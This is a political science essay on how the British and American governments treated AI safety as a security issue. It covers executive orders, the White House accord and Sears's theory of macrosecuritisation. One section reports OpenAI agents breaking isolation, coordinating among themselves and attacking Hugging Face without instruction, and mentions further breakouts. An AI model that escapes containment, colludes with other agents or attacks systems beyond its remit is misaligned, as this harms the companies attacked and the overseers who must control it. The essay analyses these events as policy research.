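The British renaming meets the wording step, although Kyle spoke of loss of control as a catastrophe only in Munich. The evidence of acceptance is weaker, because other departments agreed to help with work that was already part of their jobs, and companies kept giving access they had promised in 2023.

The British renaming fails the measures step. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In October 2026 the institute still depended on voluntary agreements, so Kyle's security language had not led to the measure his own party had promised. Ordinary politics can easily provide a new team and a joint programme with the Home Office.

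In the American case, Lutnick was trying to remove security arguments for regulation while keeping those aimed at China. The October 2026 guidance comes closer to wording that would make AI safety a security issue, though the agencies describe incidents to manage, not a threat to survival. Congress could have shown that it accepted AI safety as a security issue by funding more oversight. Lawmakers drafted a bill that would have authorised $100 million for the centre, and a House committee considered another that would have raised its funding to $20 million. In November its allocation was still $10 million, and there was no compulsory measure.

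In Britain, people who wanted limits on dangerous AI got research instead. This is evidence against the view of some scholars and campaigners that a government's use of security language is a success in itself. The British case is also evidence against the fear that the word "security" would push out research on loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint was better founded, because the British institute's remit no longer included bias.

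The comparison can't isolate the effect of a name. The British body had far more money from the start, and the two governments differed in their politics and in their relations with the companies. Both also had to respond to the incidents of 2026. But in each country, the change that most favoured AI safety, whether new money or guidance on control incidents, came after those incidents and more than a year after the renaming.

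## Whose warnings changed American policy in 2026

The two renamings suggest that incidents did more than words to change policy. The United States in 2026 is a closer test because, within a few months, it had a serious incident, warnings from people of very different standing, and several federal measures. If standing decides whether a security claim succeeds, people of different standing should get different results when they respond to the same incident. If events decide, the same people should have more success after an incident than before it.

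### The June order

American officials were treating advanced AI as a security matter before the public knew of any attack by AI agents. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos to a small group of trusted partners. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in which he wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but brings "new national security considerations". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the first deadlines fell on 2 July, by which time officials had to make cybersecurity a priority for national security systems and the Pentagon's networks.

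Trump also set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber defence agency CISA and the Treasury were to develop a secret benchmark to decide which models were advanced enough. The NSA would run the test, and a developer could ask in advance whether an unfinished model was likely to qualify.

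The companies seem to have influenced the terms. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the requested period of access before release fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to about a month in the final order. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the final order. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, with some criticism.

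### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, but nobody had told them to attack a real company. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published the fullest accounts on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more cases of agents breaking out. These disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out, according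 to a Reuters report in CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

An incident counts as evidence about AI safety only after someone with access to the records explains it, which makes it harder to separate the influence of events from the influence of the people who describe them. Hugging Face could report that someone had broken in, but OpenAI held the records that showed who. If OpenAI had said nothing, people might have blamed ordinary criminals and taken the attack as a reason to improve passwords.

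### From "a hoax" to a new name

In mid-September, soon after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump phoned the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, where Nvidia's Jensen Huang put him on speaker. "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," Trump said. "The whole thing is a hoax." He conceded that people had to be careful but said this did not mean stopping an industry.

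In the Copenhagen School's terms, this was an attempt at desecuritisation by the country's most powerful official, about two months after the attack. But Trump was dismissing the idea that machines would take over, so he could still accept that they might hack a bank.

On 29 September Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House. That day he signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which required federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. Trump praised the technology's "limitless opportunities" and did not use the words "risk", "threat" or "security". He presented the new term as a better description of what current systems can do. Hindustan Times attributes the change to AI's poor image after a national backlash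 over electricity prices and jobs.

The new name, Super Intelligence, has the same legal meaning as artificial intelligence already had in federal law, so it may cover software as simple as a spam filter. If the official usage spreads, Bernie Sanders may have to clarify that his proposed ban on superintelligence does not apply to such software.

Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress. In the days after the deadline, journalists wrote a good deal about the term but did not report a draft.

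### What the companies signed

On the day of the lunch, Trump and six executives also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

They agreed to four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring worked. An outside auditor or evaluator would then make an independent assessment, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

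The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord at length. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which fairly describes what had gone wrong in July. They also accepted that it might one day make sense to write the four layers into law.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties. It has no common auditor appointed by the government and no agreed method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance said the administration preferred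 working with AI companies to regulating them.

The four layers resemble the way large companies control their accounts. Congress required a similar arrangement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. That law also created a public board to inspect the auditors, and the accord has no equivalent. Congress passed the law almost eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, and only after a second scandal, at the telephone company WorldCom. In early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, so the absence of a law by then is only weak evidence that Congress would never pass one.

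### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The announcement followed the meeting with company leaders (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The members include Vance and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said the group would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

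The choice of Clayton, an intelligence chief, is weaker evidence of securitisation than his title suggests. He spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020. The Force's other members include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. A group like this could oversee audits at least as easily as it could run a secret weapons programme.

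Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for a report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027.

On 12 November, members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-driven cyberattacks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and the Force's vice-chair, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Members also looked for ways to let infrastructure operators make reports without fear of legal consequences.

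Two gaps made this harder. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, had reported ten days earlier that the group did not include CISA. Experts warned that without the agency, the Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. Companies also rely on a 2015 law that protects them when they monitor their networks for threats and share what they find. In September, Congress had extended the law only until early December, so those protections could lapse while the government was asking companies to report more.

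### Other departments and other threats

Other officials adopted the new vocabulary for older purposes. The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force is meant to protect American leadership in AI from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. It will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". It takes over the work of a unit that Pam Bondi, then attorney general, announced in January after Trump ordered her to challenge state AI laws in court.

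The Pentagon renamed its digital and AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, said the mission was "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, which adds that existing programmes would continue unchanged. The administration describes a "race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence" on the government's AI website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*.

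These departments did not share the Force's concern with agents that attack without orders. The Justice Department wrote in its memorandum about people misusing AI, while the Pentagon saw the danger in having too little of it. An analyst who counted official uses of "Super Intelligence" would wrongly conclude that agencies across Washington had suddenly come to agree.

Trump's standing was enough to change the language of people who worked for him, but his new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", caught on less outside the executive branch. On 28 November he complained on social media that Shannon Bream, a Fox News presenter, still said "artificial intelligence", and announced that the SEC's chairman would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that he did not say who would have to use it.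 Relaying *The Atlantic*, the Russian site 72news's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026) reports that federal agencies had mostly switched but that lawyers doubted the SEC's power to force companies to follow. An appeals court had ruled in 2015 that the commission could not compel companies to use particular wording. Kommersant (2026), citing Bloomberg, explains that a binding rule would also need a formal procedure with an estimate of its costs, and could violate the right to free speech.

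### What each group claimed

The table lists the main claims and, in the last column, the measures that followed them. The claims did not necessarily cause those measures.

| Who | Main claim | Referent object | Audience | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president | Fears of an AI takeover are a hoax, and America must win the race | American lead in AI | Agencies, companies, voters | The new name, the voluntary accord and the Force |
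| Intelligence and defence officials | AI-driven attacks could disrupt vital services | The nation and its infrastructure | Infrastructure operators, AI developers | Voluntary testing of models, and work on reporting standards |
| Members of Congress | Little time remains to control AI agents (Warren), or superintelligence should be illegal (Sanders) | The public, or humanity | Other legislators | Briefings and bills, but no binding federal limits |
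| Company heads | The most advanced AI needs outside checks and a slower pace | Humanity, and the lead of democratic countries | The president, Congress, rival companies | Outside evaluators and the accord, but no agreed slowdown |
| Scientists | An intelligence explosion could end in a loss of control | Humanity | Heads of government, legislators | None of the compulsory measures they asked for |
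| The public | AI needs stricter rules | Jobs, household bills and neighbourhoods | Elected officials | The new name, and a change of control in Congress that had many causes |

Unlike the other groups, most of the public was not making a security claim. Someone who opposes a nearby data centre because of electricity bills does not usually think anyone's survival is at stake. Yet this was the complaint the White House tried hardest to answer with the new name.

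### Which measures were extraordinary

Very few of these measures were exceptional. Agencies routinely change names, form task forces and coordinate prosecutions, and securing the Pentagon's own networks is also routine. The June framework, the accord and the October guidance on control incidents were all voluntary. By early December the Force had discussed reporting standards but had not made them compulsory.

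The NSA's secret benchmark comes closest to an extraordinary measure, because an intelligence agency would decide which commercial products deserved special attention using a test that outsiders can't examine. Such secrecy would be hard to defend for cars or medicines. But companies were formally free to stay out. heise online jokes that developers had been "voluntold", and few companies would happily refuse a request from the White House. If companies would have suffered for refusing, the framework was more coercive than its wording suggests, though their praise for it makes this less likely.

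Joe Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked, required developers to report on the training of their models. The measures of 2026 look modest by comparison, because federal officials still relied on developers' consent, even after Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. The June framework did go further in one respect, by giving officials access to the models themselves and not just to reports about their training.

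Congress could have passed a stronger measure. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit to testing by the Department of Energy, and fine them at least $1 million a day if they released a system without complying. Neither chamber voted on it that year. If a later Congress passed a similar bill and its members cited the incidents of 2026, that would be much better evidence of securitisation than anything the president signed.

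### Whether the attack or the speakers mattered more

We can roughly compare Amodei's influence before and after the attack. No one has traced any federal measure to his long January essay about the dangers of AI. In September he asked for outside evaluators, and 17 days later the president and five other companies signed a document that included them. His standing had not changed much in the meantime, which suggests that events mattered more than the speaker's standing.

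The comparison is imperfect because his September request was more specific, the systems were more capable by then, and he and OpenAI had already promised on their own to admit evaluators. The accord mainly extended a looser version of that promise to Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and left out the rest of his plan.

The subjects officials discussed also suggest that the attack influenced policy. The June order was mostly about protecting computer networks from people who might use AI against them, while the accord and the Force's November meeting both dealt with AI systems that attack without anyone's instruction. The events of July very likely contributed to that change. The attack therefore explains much of what was on the agenda, but not why the administration's response was so mild.

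Scientists and company heads both used the same attack as evidence, with different results. The company heads had lunch at the White House and signed an accord containing something they had asked for. Hinton spoke in the Capitol to an almost entirely Democratic audience, and none of the compulsory measures that he and other scientists wanted became policy. This suggests that the speaker's standing mattered too, and that a Nobel Prize influenced this administration less than control of an AI company did.

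But the scientists asked for more than Amodei did. A power to halt a company's experiments is much harder to grant than a voluntary audit, whoever proposes it. Their detailed paper also appeared only the day before the accord, too late to affect it. The case would be clearer if independent scientists had asked for the same audits Amodei did, and the White House had refused.

Trump's record suggests that standing is not a full explanation. He had more authority than anyone else and used it to call fears of AI a hoax, yet within two months his advisers were discussing how to report attacks by AI agents. Although he could rule out a slowdown, he could not keep the subject off his government's agenda once companies began disclosing such attacks. Standing seems to have affected how far the government would go more than whether it had to deal with the problem.

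### Rivalry, business and votes

Rivalry with China doesn't easily explain the change in American policy, because officials described AI as a race both before and after the July attack. The rivalry does help explain what the government refused to do, since Trump cited it when he rejected a slowdown, and the Justice Department's memorandum starts from the same concern for American leadership. But it did not prevent all cooperation, since Trump was willing to open a dialogue with China on AI four days before he signed the accord.

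**The interests of the companies.** The cut from 90 days to about a month is the clearest sign of their influence in 2026, because officials had a stricter measure ready and dropped it after the industry objected. We can't be sure the objection was the reason, since White House officials were hostile to regulation anyway. Companies also spent money to influence elections. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, had helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposed candidates who favoured strict AI laws, while Anthropic had given $20 million to a group on the other side.

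OpenAI and Anthropic both asked in public for binding rules, though they may not have pushed hard for them in private. The administration's own dislike of regulation seems to have mattered at least as much as the companies' lobbying in keeping the rules weak. Still, the weak rules left officials dependent on the industry. A report that IANS summarised in November warned that Washington would have to rely on the companies' assurances until it could assess advanced systems for itself.

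Most Americans wanted stricter rules well before the incidents. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Of those, 58 per cent said not far enough and 21 per cent said too far. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In that poll, 80 per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

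Polls in 2026 had similar results. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 71 per cent preferred stricter guardrails and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. In a University of Massachusetts poll, 23 per cent said Trump had handled AI well and 57 per cent said he had handled it poorly. These questions differ too much from the earlier ones to show whether the attack changed anyone's mind, but a large majority had supported regulation for at least two years without this leading to a federal law.

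One reason may be that people can favour a policy without it affecting how they vote. None of these polls measured how much AI mattered to people compared with prices, health care or immigration. Gallup's question is the most informative because it included a downside, slower AI development, but many people would hardly notice that.

The midterm elections on 3 November may change this. Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January, according to IBTimes UK, which expects more pressure for tougher oversight. The result alone is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, since the president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterms since the Second World War. The order, the accord and the creation of the Force all came before the election, so it could have influenced them only if the White House was already worried about losing. The new majority will be able to hold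 hearings, demand documents from the companies and attach conditions to spending bills. To make testing compulsory, it will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

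## Whether protecting the nation or protecting humanity leads to safer policy

The people who warned Washington about AI in 2026 disagreed about what was in danger. Intelligence and defence officials warned of threats to the country and its infrastructure, while Hinton and his colleagues warned of threats to humanity. This choice of referent object may matter as much as the choice of speaker, because a government that accepts a warning will try to protect whatever the speaker said was in danger. Some scholars think that treating AI as a matter of national survival would start an arms race and make a global catastrophe more likely. Others reply that states mostly act to protect themselves, so the practical task is to find ways they can do this that also help everyone else.

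### Security claims larger than a state

The Copenhagen School mostly studied states and similar groups, which it calls the middle level of world politics. Two of its founders explain in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) that it did so because such groups easily come to see one another as threats, whereas it is hard to find an audience for security claims about single individuals or the whole world. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a clear opponent strengthens a group's sense of identity, and humanity has no such opponent.

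Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritisation for claims above this middle level. In the Cold War, the best example, leaders on both sides said they were defending a way of life meant for everyone, and they fitted local conflicts from Korea to Angola into that larger struggle. Leaders can therefore rank smaller security claims beneath a macrosecuritisation. Greece and Turkey remained bitter rivals, for instance, but their shared fear of the Soviet Union gave both a reason to stay in NATO.

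People who worry about AI hope that fear of losing control of it could restrain the rivalry between the United States and China in the same way. But the Cold War alliances united their members against other states. A speaker can also claim to defend something larger than a country while leaving out much of humanity, as politicians did when they spoke of "the free world". Such claims often lead to the same policies as national securitisation.

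### Sears's theory of why warnings for humanity fail

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why states so often fail to act against dangers that could destroy civilisation. He defended his dissertation on the subject in October 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023), and died in a fire in Montreal five months later. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial on an effective altruism forum, reproduces the summaries of his main works.

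No world government exists to accept a security claim on humanity's behalf, so Sears treats the great powers as the audience that matters. In a separate paper, he defined a great power as a state whose own capabilities could destroy humanity. He compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and found that only the United States, Russia and China qualified. Buzan and Wæver had doubted that anyone could identify the audience for a claim about humanity, and Sears narrowed it to three governments. This is realistic about who holds power, but it gives everyone else no say.

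In his account, two descriptions of a danger compete within each great power. In one, the danger threatens all of humanity and states must restrain themselves together. In the other, the main danger is that a rival will get ahead. Sears thinks three things decide which description prevails:

- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- which domestic groups can sway the government, and what they want
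- what political leaders personally believe about the threat

Warnings of a danger to all humanity fail when leaders fear a rival more. Sears applied this idea to ten cases. The table lists his verdicts and what governments did.

| Danger or proposal | Sears's verdict | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | The United States and the Soviet Union built large arsenals |
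| Spread of nuclear weapons | At least partial success | Most states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 |
| Biological weapons | At least partial success | States agreed on a ban in 1972 |
| Ozone hole | At least partial success | States signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
| Nuclear winter (smoke from burning cities blocking sunlight) | At least partial success | Washington and Moscow began cutting their arsenals in the late 1980s |
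| Global warming | Failure | Emissions kept rising after the 1992 climate convention |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | No nuclear-armed state joined the 2017 treaty |
| Artificial intelligence | Failure, as of 2022 | The great powers agreed no binding limits |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Most governments set targets too weak to meet their own temperature goals |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Governments missed the targets they had set for 2020 |

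Some of the verdicts are open to dispute. Belfield (2023), a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, asks in the tribute *Nathan Sears* whether the ban on biological weapons was a success. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also considers the 1972 US-Soviet limits on anti-ballistic missiles an excellent example of great-power cooperation. With only ten cases, adding or reclassifying one changes the overall picture.

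Sears's definition of failure is also a problem. He counts an attempt as a failure if someone with standing warns that humanity is in danger and proposes a remedy, but states do not do enough to reduce the danger. Failure therefore leaves people in danger by definition, which can't be evidence that national securitisation is harmful. Sears has to show that national fears caused the inadequate response, and he studied three cases in detail to try to show this: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. The first is the most useful, because governments came closer then than they have since to giving up control of a decisive weapon.

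### The attempt to put atomic energy under international control

Scientists foresaw a nuclear arms race before anyone had a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about international control before the weapon was ready. They refused, and that September they agreed to have steps taken to make sure Bohr was not leaking secrets to the Russians.

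After Hiroshima, politicians took such ideas more seriously. In January 1946, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly created a commission to find a way to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the years from 1944 to 1951. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, Zaidi and Dafoe regard the period just after the war as a rare moment when influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on atomic weapons.

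Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the American preparations. His advisers included David Lilienthal, who chaired a large public power company, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. In March 1946 they concluded that inspections alone would not prevent cheating, since a country could use much of the same material and equipment for power stations and bombs. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that they proposed an Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that the scheme relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. If a country seized one of the authority's plants, other countries would at least know what it was doing.

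President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the commission. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a line that Williams (2005) quotes in a history for the Carnegie Endowment. His speech was about as complete a securitising move on behalf of humanity as anyone has made, because he named the danger, said failure would leave everyone living in fear, and proposed a measure that no government would have considered a few years earlier.

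Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the same steps in a different order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, which only the United States had, and work out the controls afterwards. Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its programme and admit foreign inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before they could check what the Soviet Union was building. On 1 July, while the talks continued, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

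The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet support. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, created five years later, has much weaker powers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study to help American negotiators prepare for arms talks in the 1970s, still described the plan as a serious attempt.

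Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. This largely fits Sears's theory, since leaders on each side feared the other more than the bomb. But the case also shows that naming humanity as the referent object does not determine much about the policy. Baruch's speech was about humanity, but his terms let the United States give up its monopoly last. Joseph Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before the speech, and there is little sign that he ever seriously considered international control. A fairer American offer might have had a better chance, but it would probably still have failed.

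Negotiations over superintelligence would be easier than those over nuclear weapons in one respect, because no government yet has it to give up. But they would also be harder because AI is difficult to detect, which Hatz notes is an objection critics raise to the nuclear comparison. An inspector can count uranium mines and enrichment plants, but two data centres that look identical from outside may be doing different work.

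### How a dangerous technology becomes hard to remove

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. Part of the explanation is the Collingridge dilemma: people can change a new technology most easily when they know least about the harm it will do, and by the time they understand the harm, too many institutions depend on the technology. In 1946 leaders still disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity, and Truman was only half persuaded. By the time hydrogen bombs had removed most of the doubt, armies and alliances relied on nuclear weapons.

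The other part concerns rare disasters. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, although a nuclear war would be far worse than the wars they prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent a year. A president would face a risk of about 4 per cent over a four-year term, which may seem acceptable if the weapons prevent conventional wars. Over a century, the risk would be about 63 per cent. Each generation gets the benefits and leaves most of the danger to later ones, so each has a reason to keep the weapons.

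Surveys suggest that most people don't consciously make this calculation. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. They tend to see it as a distant worry or as something they can do nothing about. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find a similar tendency among policymakers, who "eternalize" dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change, seeing them as permanent and therefore no longer urgent.

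Countries can reverse lock-in, at least in part. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. But no great power has disarmed completely, and the remaining warheads are enough to cause a catastrophe.

Whether AI will follow the same path depends on what kind of risk it poses. If developers can make the first superintelligent system safe and it stays safe, the dangerous period might be short, and the comparison with nuclear weapons would not hold. If each new system brings new dangers, the risk in any one year might look small next to the profits, and governments might never find a good moment to stop. In either case, companies and armies are already building AI into their work, which will make later limits harder to impose.

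### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is the best-known argument for putting the nation first. It treated a government takeover of advanced AI as almost certain. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that by 2027 AI systems could do the work of AI researchers and set off an intelligence explosion, which would give the leading country a decisive military advantage.

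He also considered the danger of losing control of AI. He thought researchers could probably solve the problem, but they might need several months of careful work just when progress was fastest. A country would need a comfortable lead to take that time without being overtaken, and a few weeks would not be enough. His worst fear was that China would steal an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion, which would eliminate both the lead and the time for safety work. He therefore wanted far better security in the laboratories and, eventually, a government project. He reasoned that American strength would also protect the rest of the world.

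A critic on an online forum soon criticised the essay as national securitisation. Aschenbrenner used "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of his seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger that advanced AI poses to humanity, while three described a race with China. The critic also complained that he dismissed a pause in a few words without explaining why it was impossible.

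The counts accurately reflect Aschenbrenner's emphasis, but they don't refute him. Someone can mention the nation constantly because they think it is the best way to protect everyone. The critic admits that Aschenbrenner was probably not a simple nationalist and believed that American values would benefit the whole world.

The more serious charge is that his forecast could be self-fulfilling, a criticism Leicht later made as well. The critic also doubts that a country would ever use its lead for safety, because people who think survival depends on supremacy never feel far enough ahead. There is some historical support for this. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no serious programme, only one, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile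 gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out to have only a handful of long-range missiles.

There is much less evidence that the essay itself changed policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that in November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. The timing is consistent with Aschenbrenner's influence, but nobody has shown that he inspired the recommendation. The American measures of 2026 relied on voluntary agreements with companies, which are very different from the project he predicted.

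### Whether interests matter more than words

One reader of the forum critique replied that military and economic incentives might drive governments towards a race whatever anyone wrote. Stalin's bomb programme is a good example, because he could see for himself that the American bomb meant he was no longer the only leader feared in Europe.

Interests also explain Sears's cases fairly well. The great powers cooperated when they had to give up little that they valued, or when others had to give up more. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers considered such weapons unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricted states without nuclear weapons. The ozone agreement fits too, since industry could sell substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Where cooperation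 failed, success would have required governments to surrender their own nuclear arsenals, cut back on fossil fuels or stop clearing land for farming. The nuclear winter case is less clear, because the superpowers did cut their arsenals, although both kept more than enough weapons.

Rhetoric still matters, because leaders have to decide where their interests lie. Sears's own theory included the distribution of power as a cause alongside rhetoric. For AI, much depends on whether leaders believe an advanced system will obey them. An obedient system would be a major military asset, and the record suggests that no great power would give one up. A system that might turn on its owner is more like a biological weapon, which can infect the army that uses it.

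If so, people who want international limits should explain to each government why uncontrolled AI would endanger that government. Lewis-Jones (2025) similarly concludes in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that nuclear weapons policies meant to secure humanity's survival succeed only if states see them as serving their own national security. The Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to support this. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons.

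### When national measures protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe how a state trying only to protect itself can make other countries safer. Suppose a government fears that terrorists will use AI to develop a biological weapon. It might require AI companies to limit what their models can do in biology, or require DNA synthesis firms to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The government would be trying to protect its own citizens, but other countries would benefit too, because an epidemic would spread across borders.

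The second example concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's permission. The United States might order companies to guard them better to keep them from China. This purpose is hostile, but the same security measures would also keep out criminals and terrorists, and might prevent a theft from speeding up the AI race.

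National action can also prepare the way for a treaty. The United States had renounced biological weapons by the time states negotiated the 1972 convention. A government can start with agencies it already has, while an international agreement needs the consent of rivals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that whether officials aim to protect the nation or humanity matters less than how they describe the threat and which measures they choose.

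Limits on biological capabilities are the more convincing example because they reduce a danger that all governments share, and they work whether or not anyone is ahead. Better security for model weights helps prevent theft, but it does nothing about a dangerous system that its own developer is running, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Security rules can also shut out independent researchers, and they offer less protection if companies elsewhere publish the weights of similar models.

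National measures harm others when officials see the rival as a greater danger than the technology. Governments may then put AI into weapons, spend more on the race and accept less testing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe an extreme scenario in which a state that fears permanent inferiority bombs a rival's data centres before the rival can finish its system. The attack might delay a dangerous technology, but it could also start a war between nuclear powers.

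A useful test of a measure is whether its supporters would welcome a rival doing the same. An American official should be glad if China also limited what its models can do in biology, but would not welcome a Chinese military build-up that copied the American one. Chip export controls also fail this test because they are meant to keep one side ahead. They might still reduce the danger if they slowed development overall.

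### Who speaks for humanity

Even if national securitisation is risky, securitisation on behalf of humanity is not necessarily safe. Sears proposed "existential security" as a policy framework for protecting humankind as national security protects a state. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcome his attempt to think carefully about the subject but doubt that the idea of security can be transferred so easily from the state to the planet. National security developed alongside sovereign states, secrecy and emergency powers, and applying it to humanity may unintentionally bring these with it.

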